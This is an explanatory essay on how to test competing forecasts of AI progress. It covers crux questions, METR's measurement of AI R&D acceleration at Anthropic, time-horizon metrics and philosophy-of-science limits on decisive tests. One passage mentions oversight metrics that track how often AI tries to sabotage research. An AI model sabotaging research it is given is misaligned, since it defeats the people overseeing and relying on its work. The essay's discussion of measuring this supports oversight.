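| Catastrophe, if there is no such finding | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

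The compromise between their probabilities for the finding is 22%. VOD then gives an expected reduction in disagreement of 5.35%, which Rosenberg and colleagues translate into a gap that shrinks from 22.7 points to 21.5.

Even this small gain depends on whose probability we use. The expected gap is 0.15 × 30.3 + 0.85 × 19.2, or 20.9 points, using Blake's 15%, and 22.7 points using Yael's 31.5%, so Yael expects no narrowing. Blake expects some only because he considers the finding less likely than Yael does, and so thinks Yael will probably become less worried.

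Most of the expected convergence comes from the concerned group becoming less worried if several years pass without METR finding dangerous abilities. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if METR did find them, but gives that only a 1% chance. Some of the concerned group would also become less worried after such a finding, because it would mean that evaluations were working or that governments were likely to respond.

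A divergent crux is a question whose answer should widen a disagreement. The strongest example for 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their own estimates of the probability of catastrophe had halved. Riley, a concerned participant, put the probability at 30% and would lower it to 15% if they did and raise it to 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, put it at one in a billion and would keep that estimate whatever the answer. Both thought the researchers were unlikely to change their estimates that much, so the gap between Riley and Claire should grow from 30 percentage points to about 33.

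People can also agree that an event matters but disagree about what it means. The concerned group's median probability that world output would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070 was 43%, and the sceptics' was 2%. This gap would make the event a promising test if participants agreed on what such growth meant. However, ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some would see it as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, and others as a warning that dangerous AI was close.

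Six of the questions would not have changed the median participant's estimate in either group. These included whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year on average from 2023 to 2030 and whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before their release. A ranking of tests is valid only for the ultimate question the forecasters had in mind, which here was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Economic growth could still be a good test of *AI 2027* against the normal technology view, because it may be strong evidence of how fast AI is spreading.

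### Why the groups wanted different evidence

The concerned group's most informative questions were mainly about alignment, such as whether AI would show the abilities in the METR question or whether researchers would find a solution that should work in principle. The sceptics' questions were about technologies that could kill everyone and about AI that actually sought power, for example by swinging an election.

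These preferences follow from how each group reasoned. The sceptics thought that many separate things would have to go wrong before humanity died out, and they doubted arguments untested in the real world, so a demonstration of a step not yet seen in practice would influence them a lot. The concerned group thought that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive alongside AI far more capable than people, so progress on alignment would influence them most. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested another reason the concerned group relied on theory: people who predict a break with the past have to explain why it will happen, while their opponents can point to the historical record.

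Much of the disagreement was also about timing. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. An observation in 2030 can provide little evidence about what happens in the centuries after AI becomes highly capable.

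Apart from the question about growth, the most informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from an earlier FRI tournament, asked again in 2030, would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. In 2022 the median was about 0.4%. For the concerned group, it was the question about the five alignment researchers.

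| Question | Sceptics' median (% of maximum VOI) | Concerned group's median (% of maximum VOI) |
|---|---|---|
| Will superforecasters become much more worried? | 1.15 | 0.43 |
| Will alignment researchers become much less worried? | 0 | 2.43 |

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants simply planned to copy their peers. If people whose judgement you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something that would convince you too, even if you can't say now what it will be. A question about peers can therefore cover kinds of evidence that nobody has thought of yet. But it makes a poor indicator, because it doesn't specify what to measure and can be answered only after the peers have reacted. It is more useful as an interview prompt. If an expert says that a colleague's change of mind would sway them, the interviewer can ask what the colleague might have seen.

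### Double crux

Two people can look for a shared test without a research team. The Center for Applied Rationality taught a technique for this, called double crux, at its workshops. The two people start with a claim they disagree about, and each looks for a second claim that would change their mind about the first if they came to see it differently. If the same second claim would do this for both of them, and they disagree about it too, it is a double crux. They can then set the first claim aside and look for evidence on the second, repeating the process until they reach something they can check.

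The *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor could usefully start with the question, raised earlier, of whether a superintelligence would overcome outside obstacles. Nobody can observe that yet, so they would have to find a related question they can test now. They might ask whether today's AI systems get through regulators' approval procedures faster than earlier systems did, and whether either side would care about the answer.

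Double crux takes an afternoon and doesn't require probabilities, which suits people who, like Narayanan and Kapoor, distrust numerical estimates of catastrophe. But it works best when a disagreement depends on one or two claims. Blake and Yael would probably not have found such a claim, because even their best question would have left them about 20 points apart. The Forecasting Research Institute suspects that this is normal. It argues that if a single question could largely settle a big disagreement, the two people would already disagree less. That argument fails when they disagree strongly about the answer to the question, as Alice and Bob did in the earlier example, where almost the whole dispute about doom came from their different probabilities for AGI.

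*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay on joint work with Rajashree Agrawal, proposes a middle way in which each person draws their own conditional tree and then makes forecasts on the other's. This exposes differences that a common list of questions can hide. For instance, one person may think a single factor, "institutional competence", decides how a government will handle every crisis, while another judges each crisis separately. The first person would find two questions about different crises nearly redundant, while the second would find them equally important.

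### Whether people know what would change their minds

VOI and VOD depend on people's predictions of their own future beliefs, and both studies give reasons to distrust those predictions. Concerned participants mostly said new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates. But during those two months, several lowered their estimates substantially because policymakers had started to pay attention.

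Answers also changed with the time people spent on them. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about two incidents in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people by 2030. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant said this would raise the probability of catastrophe to 37%. In the one-hour version, the median answer was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%, probably because such incidents would show that AI was dangerous but might also provoke a strong response, and people weigh these two effects differently. A reader raised the same issue about the question on administrative disempowerment, an event the concerned experts expected to nearly double the risk. In its reply, the Forecasting Research Institute warned against reading too much into answers from so few people.

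The sceptics' very low probabilities are also a problem. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever moving to 1%, so nearly all the ways they could change their mind are either tiny or very unlikely. Their VOI scores also depend on whether they can tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.2% one, and we have little evidence that anyone can do that for events decades away.

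The samples were also too small to rank individual questions reliably. In the conditional-trees study, none of the differences between them was statistically significant. To screen questions with little effort, the researchers had asked colleagues to guess which ones the concerned experts would value. For the 2030 questions, these guesses were misleading. The experts' second favourite had been drawn at random from the bottom half of the list.

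Both methods take a lot of work. Experts were happy to suggest events but much less willing to spend hours rating questions. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that each produce only one or two finished questions, and using language models or crowds to help generate and filter questions. A small organisation could reasonably do no more than this, and use the scores only to discard questions nobody finds informative.

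### Later work

Language models may be able to write some of the crux questions. *The promise of conditional forecasting* reports a tournament at Manifest 2023, a forecasting conference, where half of the participants wrote crux questions for hard topics, such as the share of married couples worldwide who will be of the same sex in 2050. A version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task also wrote questions. The other half of the participants judged the questions by making conditional forecasts, without knowing which were the model's. On average, they rated the model's questions as more informative than the human ones. The tournament was too small to support firm conclusions, and unlike *CruxBench*, it relied on predicted rather than measured changes of belief.

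Nobody can yet check most of FRI's own questions against measured changes, since they resolve in 2030 or later. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the participants again at that point to see whether their beliefs have changed as they predicted. A few of the conditional-tree questions have earlier dates, including one for 2026 about AI helping to develop AI. The answer is "yes" if at least two of these three conditions hold:

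- Reputable journals have published at least three review articles that AI wrote by itself.
- At least three apps that AI wrote by itself are in commercial use.
- More than 70% of leading mechanical engineering authors say in a survey that they couldn't do their current research without AI.

Someone would have to run the survey and decide whether an app that a person had planned and corrected still counts as written by AI alone. None of the three conditions measures how much AI speeds up AI research, so even a clear "yes" would give little evidence about the event the expert had in mind.

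## Turning a predicted difference into a measurement

Two people could agree on every available fact and still disagree about whether the prediction "AI research automation will accelerate AI progress" has come true. One might point to programmers who now produce far more code, while the other waits for better models to arrive faster than before. To turn the prediction into a test, they have to agree in advance on what to measure, where the data will come from, what to compare the data with, which results would favour each side, and what to do if the result is unclear.

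### From a sentence to a number

In August 2026, METR sent staff to Anthropic to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Over eleven weeks, they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. The findings appear in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the case.

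The public part relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that the models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

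The answer depended heavily on choices that the original sentence does not specify. Alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. When Anthropic's unreleased models are included, the data do not fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with otherwise no change of pace, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see that pattern.

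AI may not be the only cause of the faster pace. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this guess substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised it by a factor of 1.8.

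In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three links. Better AI does more research work, this work increases total research effort even if compute is limited, and the added effort produces better AI. Davidson considers the first link much stronger than he did before METR's report, but has changed his view of the second only slightly. A twofold speed-up rules out the strictest theories of a compute bottleneck, but compute could still become a bottleneck later. We need at least one more measurement to find out whether progress will keep accelerating.

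### A written test

This table specifies how to take that reading.

| Part of the test | Specification |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Yearly gain in AECI by Anthropic's best model, released or not, divided by the yearly gain in the baseline period |
| Data source | Anthropic's internal scores, which an outside evaluator checks |
| Baseline | March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Date | Gains from November 2026 to October 2027, with a result by the end of January 2028 |
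| Thresholds | 4 or more counts as further acceleration; less than 2.5 counts as none |
| Unclear result | From 2.5 up to 4, neither side wins and the evaluator repeats the test six months later |
| Missing data | If Anthropic withholds the scores, the test is void |

The two thresholds are far apart because the measurement is imprecise. If the next estimate has the same relative error as METR's, the interval would be about 1.6 to 2.9 for a reading of 2 and about 3.2 to 5.9 for a reading of 4. A single threshold at 3 would often give the wrong result.

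Next, each side has to say what it expects. *AI 2027* depends on further acceleration. Toner and colleagues adapted their diagrams of the Amdahl's law and expanding pie models from a post by Kapoor, but the second of these allows very fast progress, so an analyst should ask Kapoor for probabilities instead of guessing them. Suppose the two sides gave these:

| Result | Side that expects further acceleration | Side that expects bottlenecks | Likelihood ratio |
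|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| From 2.5 up to 4 | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| Less than 2.5 | 10% | 60% | 1/6 |

An unclear result would then leave the odds unchanged, and neither side could later claim it as a victory.

The measure also has to match the predicted quantity. *AI 2027* gives speed-ups for algorithms, whereas AECI also rises when companies train models with more compute. Suppose algorithms and compute each contribute half of the baseline progress, and compute keeps growing at the same rate. The 4-fold speed-up that *AI 2027* expects from a superhuman coder would then raise the growth of AECI only 2.5-fold (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1). A reading of 4 would require algorithms to improve 7 times as fast as at baseline. The *AI 2027* team should therefore expect a reading of 4 only if it thinks AI will be well past the superhuman coder stage by October 2027. The team has moved its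 dates since 2025, so it too should give its probabilities.

Anthropic's experience shows why a test needs a rule for unclear results. The company's safety policy sets a threshold: AI that compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up progress significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

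No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could have avoided this dispute with a rule that counts the threshold as crossed if the estimate's confidence interval includes it. The result also depends on the baseline, because if progress was already faster in 2024 and 2025 than in the years before, a doubling since then is more than a doubling of the 2018–2024 pace.

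### Whether the number measures the claim

Construct validity is how well a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. AECI measures success on well-specified tasks, but the claim is about AI progress in general. Epoch AI tested several capability measures for a change of pace and found acceleration in three, mostly in programming and mathematics. Computers can easily check answers in those fields, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for correct answers. Abilities that are harder to check may not have accelerated as much.

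The result can also depend on the scale. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that we can't say whether AI is accelerating unless each extra point on the scale represents the same improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. No measure of AI capability has this property. For example, suppose AI can complete tasks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours in four successive years. Progress is accelerating if we count hours, because the yearly gains are 1, 2 and 4, but steady if we count doublings, because there is one each year. Specifying the scale in a written test can prevent an argument about the result, but it can't show that the scale is the right one.

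Benchmarks also become saturated, which means that the best models solve nearly all of the problems and their scores no longer show which model is better. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Saturation can hide an acceleration, because scores level off near the maximum however fast the models improve.

Contamination has the opposite effect. If a model has seen the test questions during training, its score may reflect memory instead of ability. Sarma and colleagues recommend replacing the questions every month, generating them during the test, or strictly limiting access to them. These measures make contamination less likely, but a test with new questions every month needs a way to keep its difficulty constant.

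### Three families of indicators

No single indicator avoids all of these problems, so Toner and colleagues propose three families:

- **Broad capabilities.** These include completing long tasks, handling "messy" tasks with vague goals and a lot of context, and learning new skills on the job.
- **Benchmarks of AI research.** These test the tasks that AI researchers do.
- **Signs inside companies.** Examples are spending, hiring, the size of the tasks that staff give to AI, and how long companies use models internally before releasing them.

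For the second family, they arrange research tasks on a ladder, roughly from the easiest to automate to the hardest:

1. software and hardware engineering, such as debugging and chip design
2. conducting experiments, including gathering and analysing data
3. ideation, such as proposing experiments and drawing lessons from them
4. strategy and leadership, such as choosing a direction for a whole research programme

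Toner and colleagues, writing in January 2026, knew of no benchmarks for the two highest rungs. AI has to master those rungs before it can fully automate research, so the most important evidence may appear only shortly before full automation. Their partial solution is to measure how long AI takes to move from each rung to the next. If AI takes two years to get from the first rung to the second but only six months to get from the second to the third, it may reach the top rung soon.

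METR has since tested models on some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. The results are some evidence of a bottleneck, but one round of tests can't show how long it will last.

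The first two families can provide leading indicators, which change before the event of interest, because AI has to be able to do a task before companies can hand it over to AI. Signs inside companies are usually trailing indicators, which change afterwards. They reflect real use but may come too late. In a rapid transition, AI could take over most of the researchers' work before the company changed its hiring.

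Whether an indicator is leading or trailing depends on which event it is compared with. Sarma and colleagues call the acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid capability gains, while Toner and colleagues call signs of research automation inside companies a trailing indicator. Both can be right, because such signs appear after companies have started to automate their research but possibly before the resulting AI affects anyone else.

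The RAND team's indicators overlap with CSET's and include the length of tasks AI can do alone, scores on privately held benchmarks, and researchers' opinions of how much AI helps them. The team puts more emphasis on the speed of assessment, since annual assessments would be too slow if AI changed dramatically in the late 2020s. The "current status" column in its indicator table dates from early 2026 and needs updating before use. In February 2026, for example, the longest measured time horizon was about 12 hours, less than half the figure METR reported that November.

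### Metrics of AI research automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Four mainly concern human oversight, such as how often AI tries to sabotage research and whether reviewers catch faults in its work. This table lists the other ten, which concern how much research AI does or how fast it progresses. The last column combines the paper's suggestions with routes that follow from its descriptions of the metrics.

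| Metric | Sign of automation or faster progress | Main weakness | How outsiders might get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | Scores rise, especially outside programming | Real research is messier | Test public models |
| AI, people and mixed teams on the same tasks | AI does best alone | Results depend on the people and tasks | Run their own trials |
| Compute needed for a given score | Falls faster each year | Doesn't reveal the cause | Estimate from published results |
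| Staff reports of time saved | Savings grow | Subjective | Design a standard survey for companies |
| AI's part in major decisions | Staff adopt more of its proposals | Staff may understate it | Confidential reports to governments |
| Researchers' use of time | More time spent directing and checking AI | Time is a poor guide to output | Supply tracking software to companies |
| Number and performance of researchers | Fewer researchers, with wider gaps between them | Hiring has many other causes | Count profiles on sites such as LinkedIn |
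| Use of compute | More goes to AI working inside the company | Depends on the market too | Estimate from spending, or get confidential reports |
| Compute's share of research spending | Rises | Larger training runs also raise it | Industry totals through governments |
| Actions AI may take without approval | The list grows | Practice may differ from policy | Ask companies for summaries |

Outsiders can use the first three metrics without a company's help, but only for public models. The others require company data or rough estimates. Some metrics can also move in an unexpected direction. For example, a company could hire more researchers as automation advances, because they may become more valuable while AI still needs their guidance.

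Even accurate metrics may give no warning that research is about to speed up. Chan and colleagues point out that a single task left to people could hold research back, and that automating it could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the metrics. If AI does its share of the work instantly, then by Amdahl's law an increase in that share from 95% to 99%, which would look small on a chart of automation, raises the maximum speed-up from 20-fold to 100-fold.

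Companies might exaggerate automation in these figures to attract investors or understate it to avoid regulation. Outside evaluators can check the figures if they have access to internal data, as METR did, but the public may still not see the evidence, as the redactions show. Governments could collect the most sensitive figures in confidence and publish industry totals. Toner and colleagues warn that strict disclosure laws might backfire, because companies that now share information informally could let their lawyers decide what to release. They also suggest protecting whistleblowers, since existing laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct.

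### The time horizon

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known indicator in the first family. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR calculated it from 228 software tasks:

1. Software engineers attempt each task while METR times them, usually about four times per task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's value.
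2. Each AI system attempts the tasks repeatedly without help, and a program checks whether it succeeds.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success, p, to the task's length in human time, t. The constants α and β describe how capable the system is and how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

4. The time horizon is the length at which p is 50%. The left side is then zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

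Suppose a system has an α of 4 and a β of 0.8, with t in minutes. Its time horizon is 2⁵, or 32 minutes. For an 80% success rate, the left side is 1.39 and the task length falls to just under 10 minutes. A manager who needs reliable work would care more about the 80% figure.

METR ignores how long the AI takes, so a horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean the AI works for 27 hours. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks. Even within software, equal increases in the horizon may not represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly changes for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

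By early 2026, the tasks had become too easy. Most of the tasks used in the original calculation took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's February progress report (2026). METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) attributes the wide interval to near-saturation of the task set and adds that METR often had to guess how long the longest tasks would take a person.

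METR therefore added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

METR's data give a more reliable estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing than of how long they are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in METR's figures for how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of that size would shift the estimated date at which AI crosses a given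 horizon by more than four months. A government that uses a horizon as a trigger should allow for this error. The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which the reanalysis could not rule out.

The faster growth is only weak evidence that AI is accelerating its own development. Cotra puts the pace from 2019 through 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year, compared with more than three now. AI's help with research could explain the difference, but so could the growing use of reinforcement learning on tasks like those in METR's tests.

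### Self-report and measured speed

People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their own work, so researchers' impressions may be unreliable, though they are easy to collect and Toner and colleagues consider them especially valuable. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI use for each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%.

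This result applies to early-2025 tools and to people who already knew their code well, so it doesn't show that AI slows down researchers at AI companies today. *We are changing our developer productivity experiment design* (METR, 2026) describes a later round of the experiment. The raw results showed some evidence of a speed-up, and conversations with participants suggested that AI helped them more than it had helped developers a year earlier. But METR considers the data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. It had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably affected who took part. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, so METR couldn't reliably measure how long they spent on each task.

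Staff surveys at AI companies raise the same doubts. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's survey of how staff used its model provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the sample size and to the questions' wording and level of detail, and cited its own earlier findings that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

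Accurate figures can also mislead if they measure different things. Anthropic reported that its staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. AI progress also speeds up less than researchers do, partly because experiments still need compute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if staff worked 4 times as fast, AI progress would be only about 1.75 times as fast. A company could therefore truthfully report an eightfold increase in code while its AI progress had less than doubled in speed.

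## Why a result can leave both scenarios standing

Even a carefully specified test can't separate two scenarios if both sides expect the same result. At CSET's July 2025 workshop on automated AI research, people from both sides spent two days looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none.

Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who had taken part, then brought people behind both accounts together to write down what they agreed on. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published the result that November in the magazine Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

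### What both sides expected

Much of the agreement concerns the years before "strong AGI", which the essay defines as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and cooperate at least as well as the best humans. Until then, both sides regard AI as a normal technology. When AI takes over one part of AI research, they expect another part to hold up the work, so research as a whole speeds up but not dramatically. They also agreed on more specific points:

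- By 2027 or 2028, a single AI system could outscore human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.
- At the end of 2029, AI might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably on an ordinary website.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and early that year people will still do most jobs.
- AI will not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029, a prediction that already looks too cautious.
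- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

Both accounts would therefore fit a result in which AI systems got near-perfect benchmark scores but made mistakes when booking flights. The wording of the first two points makes them even less useful as tests, because calling a result possible or unsurprising doesn't rule out the opposite result.

The two sides disagree about what high scores mean. Kapoor and Narayanan think benchmarks measure real work poorly, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but considers it smaller. It treats some benchmarks, such as a set of research engineering problems called RE-Bench, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. More benchmark scores can't settle this disagreement. Researchers would have to compare how well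 models score with how much they get done at work.

Kapoor and Narayanan agree in the essay that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. But a government that waited for this result would learn which scenario was right only after the technology it was preparing for had arrived.

Kapoor and colleagues ended by promising to work together on metrics that would distinguish the two futures in advance, but no joint set seems to have appeared since. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor had already described separate plans to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system for when agents become capable enough to transform particular kinds of work. They think such capability is necessary for a large impact but not always sufficient, so an alarm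 would count against their view without refuting it.

### How each side can explain a surprise

Both scenarios can also remain plausible after a result that one side didn't expect. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect rapid AI progress and people who expect a plateau both hold assumptions that make contrary evidence look temporary.

If AI models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, that result can fit both slow and fast progress. Someone who expects slow progress takes it as a sign that the models lack general intelligence. Someone who expects fast progress blames the software that connects the model to the computer, and predicts that performance will jump once developers improve it.

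The second example is the reverse of the first. AI automates a growing share of research tasks, and someone who expects fast progress argues that this will speed up automation of the rest. Someone who expects slow progress replies that the automated tasks were unusually easy to describe and check. If so, rapid progress on them only brings researchers to the next obstacle sooner.

Both replies are reasonable, and either might be true, but each side can use its reply to explain almost any observation made before AI automates AI research. Slow adoption before that point is compatible with the AI Futures Project's view, since it expects self-improvement to remove the obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor can likewise accept a technical breakthrough, because they think the external limits would remain. They report that as evidence about the speed of diffusion accumulates, each side seems to become more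 certain of its own interpretation.

Sarma and colleagues raise the possibility that the field is in what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which researchers don't share standards for what counts as evidence. If so, more data might not settle the dispute until somebody finds a better way to frame it.

### Decisive experiments

The biophysicist John Platt thought that scientists could avoid such stalemates. In "Strong Inference", published in *Science* in 1964, he asked why some fields, such as molecular biology, advanced so much faster than others. His answer was that their researchers routinely followed these steps:

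1. Think of several alternative hypotheses.
2. Devise an experiment whose possible results would each exclude at least one of them.
3. Carry it out so as to get a clean result.
4. Divide the surviving hypotheses into more specific ones and start again.

Platt recommended asking anyone with a theory what experiment could disprove it, and asking anyone with an experiment what theory it could disprove. These are good questions to ask anyone who proposes an AI scenario. But the second question assumes that a result can exclude a hypothesis, and the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a result in physics never excludes a hypothesis in isolation.

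Duhem's example was an experiment on light. Newton's followers believed that light consists of particles and that water attracts them, so light should travel faster in water than in air. The rival wave theory implied that it should travel more slowly. In 1850 Léon Foucault found that it does travel more slowly, and many physicists considered the matter closed. Duhem pointed out that the experiment had refuted only the combination of particles with everything else Newton's followers believed about them. They could have kept the particles and changed their account of how water affects them. And no one could be sure that the particle and wave theories were the only possibilities. Albert Einstein had proposed a new kind of light particle the year before Duhem's book appeared, and physicists now accept that light has properties of both waves and particles.

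In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), the philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument to all our beliefs about the world. We can keep any belief, whatever we observe, if we change enough of the others. In an extreme case, we could say we hallucinated the observation. The Duhem-Quine problem is the difficulty of deciding which assumption to blame.

Some ways of saving a theory are still better than others. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew of all the planets. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune within about one degree of that position. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another unknown planet, called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for decades and never found it. Einstein's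 general theory of relativity explained the oddity in 1915 without an extra planet.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos described this difference in 1970. He divided a research programme into a hard core of claims that its supporters won't give up and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. A programme is progressive if its adjustments lead to new predictions and some of them come true, as with Neptune. It is degenerating if the adjustments only accommodate existing observations, or if the new predictions keep failing.

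In *AI 2027*, the hard core is the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and the dates belong to the protective belt. The team can move its dates without giving up the loop, but a later date by itself only accommodates slower progress. The revision would be progressive if the new forecasts also included a new prediction that came true. For Narayanan and Kapoor, the hard core is that limits outside AI systems govern the systems' effects. They respond to figures about ChatGPT's rapid early growth by noting that it apparently took another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. That slowdown fits their distinction between curious early users and lasting changes in how people work, but it counts for little as a prediction because it had already happened.

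Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating programme, because such programmes sometimes recover. Paul Feyerabend objected that people can't use a standard without a time limit to decide when to stop. This is a problem for a government, which has to act by some date.

### Dividing the blame

Bayes' rule partly answers Duhem, because it shows how much a failed prediction should lower our confidence in each assumption. The philosopher Jon Dorling applied it to historical cases in 1979.

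Suppose an observer gives a 70% chance to a scenario in which AI research is accelerating sharply, and an independent 50% chance to the auxiliary assumption that any such acceleration would show up in public AI models within a year. If both are true, public models must improve faster than usual that year. The chance that they improve at only their usual pace is the same in all other cases. After a year, public models have improved at only their usual pace.

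| Scenario | Auxiliary assumption | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 35% | 0% |
| True | False | 35% | 54% |
| False | True | 15% | 23% |
| False | False | 15% | 23% |

The result eliminates the first row. The other three keep their relative proportions but must now add up to 100%, so each is divided by 0.65. The probability of the scenario falls from 70% to 54%, and that of the auxiliary assumption falls from 50% to 23%. The scenario's supporters are right that the auxiliary assumption is more likely to be wrong, but their scenario should still lose some support.

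There is a short way to calculate the scenario's loss:

new odds of the scenario = old odds × probability that the auxiliary assumption was false

The second factor is the observer's estimate from before the result. Here the odds go from 2.33 to 1.17.

This formula depends on the result being equally likely in all the remaining cases. Often it isn't, because the auxiliary assumption can be false without making the result likely. Suppose an ordinary year is 80% likely if the scenario is false, but only 20% likely if the scenario is true and the auxiliary assumption is false. These numbers might be right if companies could hide some of the acceleration but probably not all of it. The scenario's probability then falls to 23%.

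### Making excuses cost something

The arithmetic suggests three ways to ensure that some results would count against a scenario. The most direct is to test the auxiliary assumption separately. If an earlier test had raised the assumption's probability from 50% to 90%, the same ordinary year would have lowered the scenario's probability from 70% to 19%. If the test had instead lowered the assumption's probability to 10%, the scenario's would have fallen only to 68%, and the observer would have known in advance that the year's results could reveal little. The order of the two tests doesn't change the final probabilities, but it is better to test the assumption first, because people who have already seen the main result know which answer would favor their preferred scenario and may be biased toward it.

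This table suggests separate tests for some excuses in the AI dispute.

| Observation | Excuse | Separate test |
|---|---|---|
| AI struggles with a mouse and keyboard | The connecting software is at fault | Give the same model better software, or let it do the same task through text commands |
| AI automates most programming at AI companies | Programming is unusually easy to specify and check | Give AI research tasks that have no automatic score |
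| AI progress slows despite better AI researchers | There is a temporary shortage of compute | See whether progress also slows in projects with plenty of compute |

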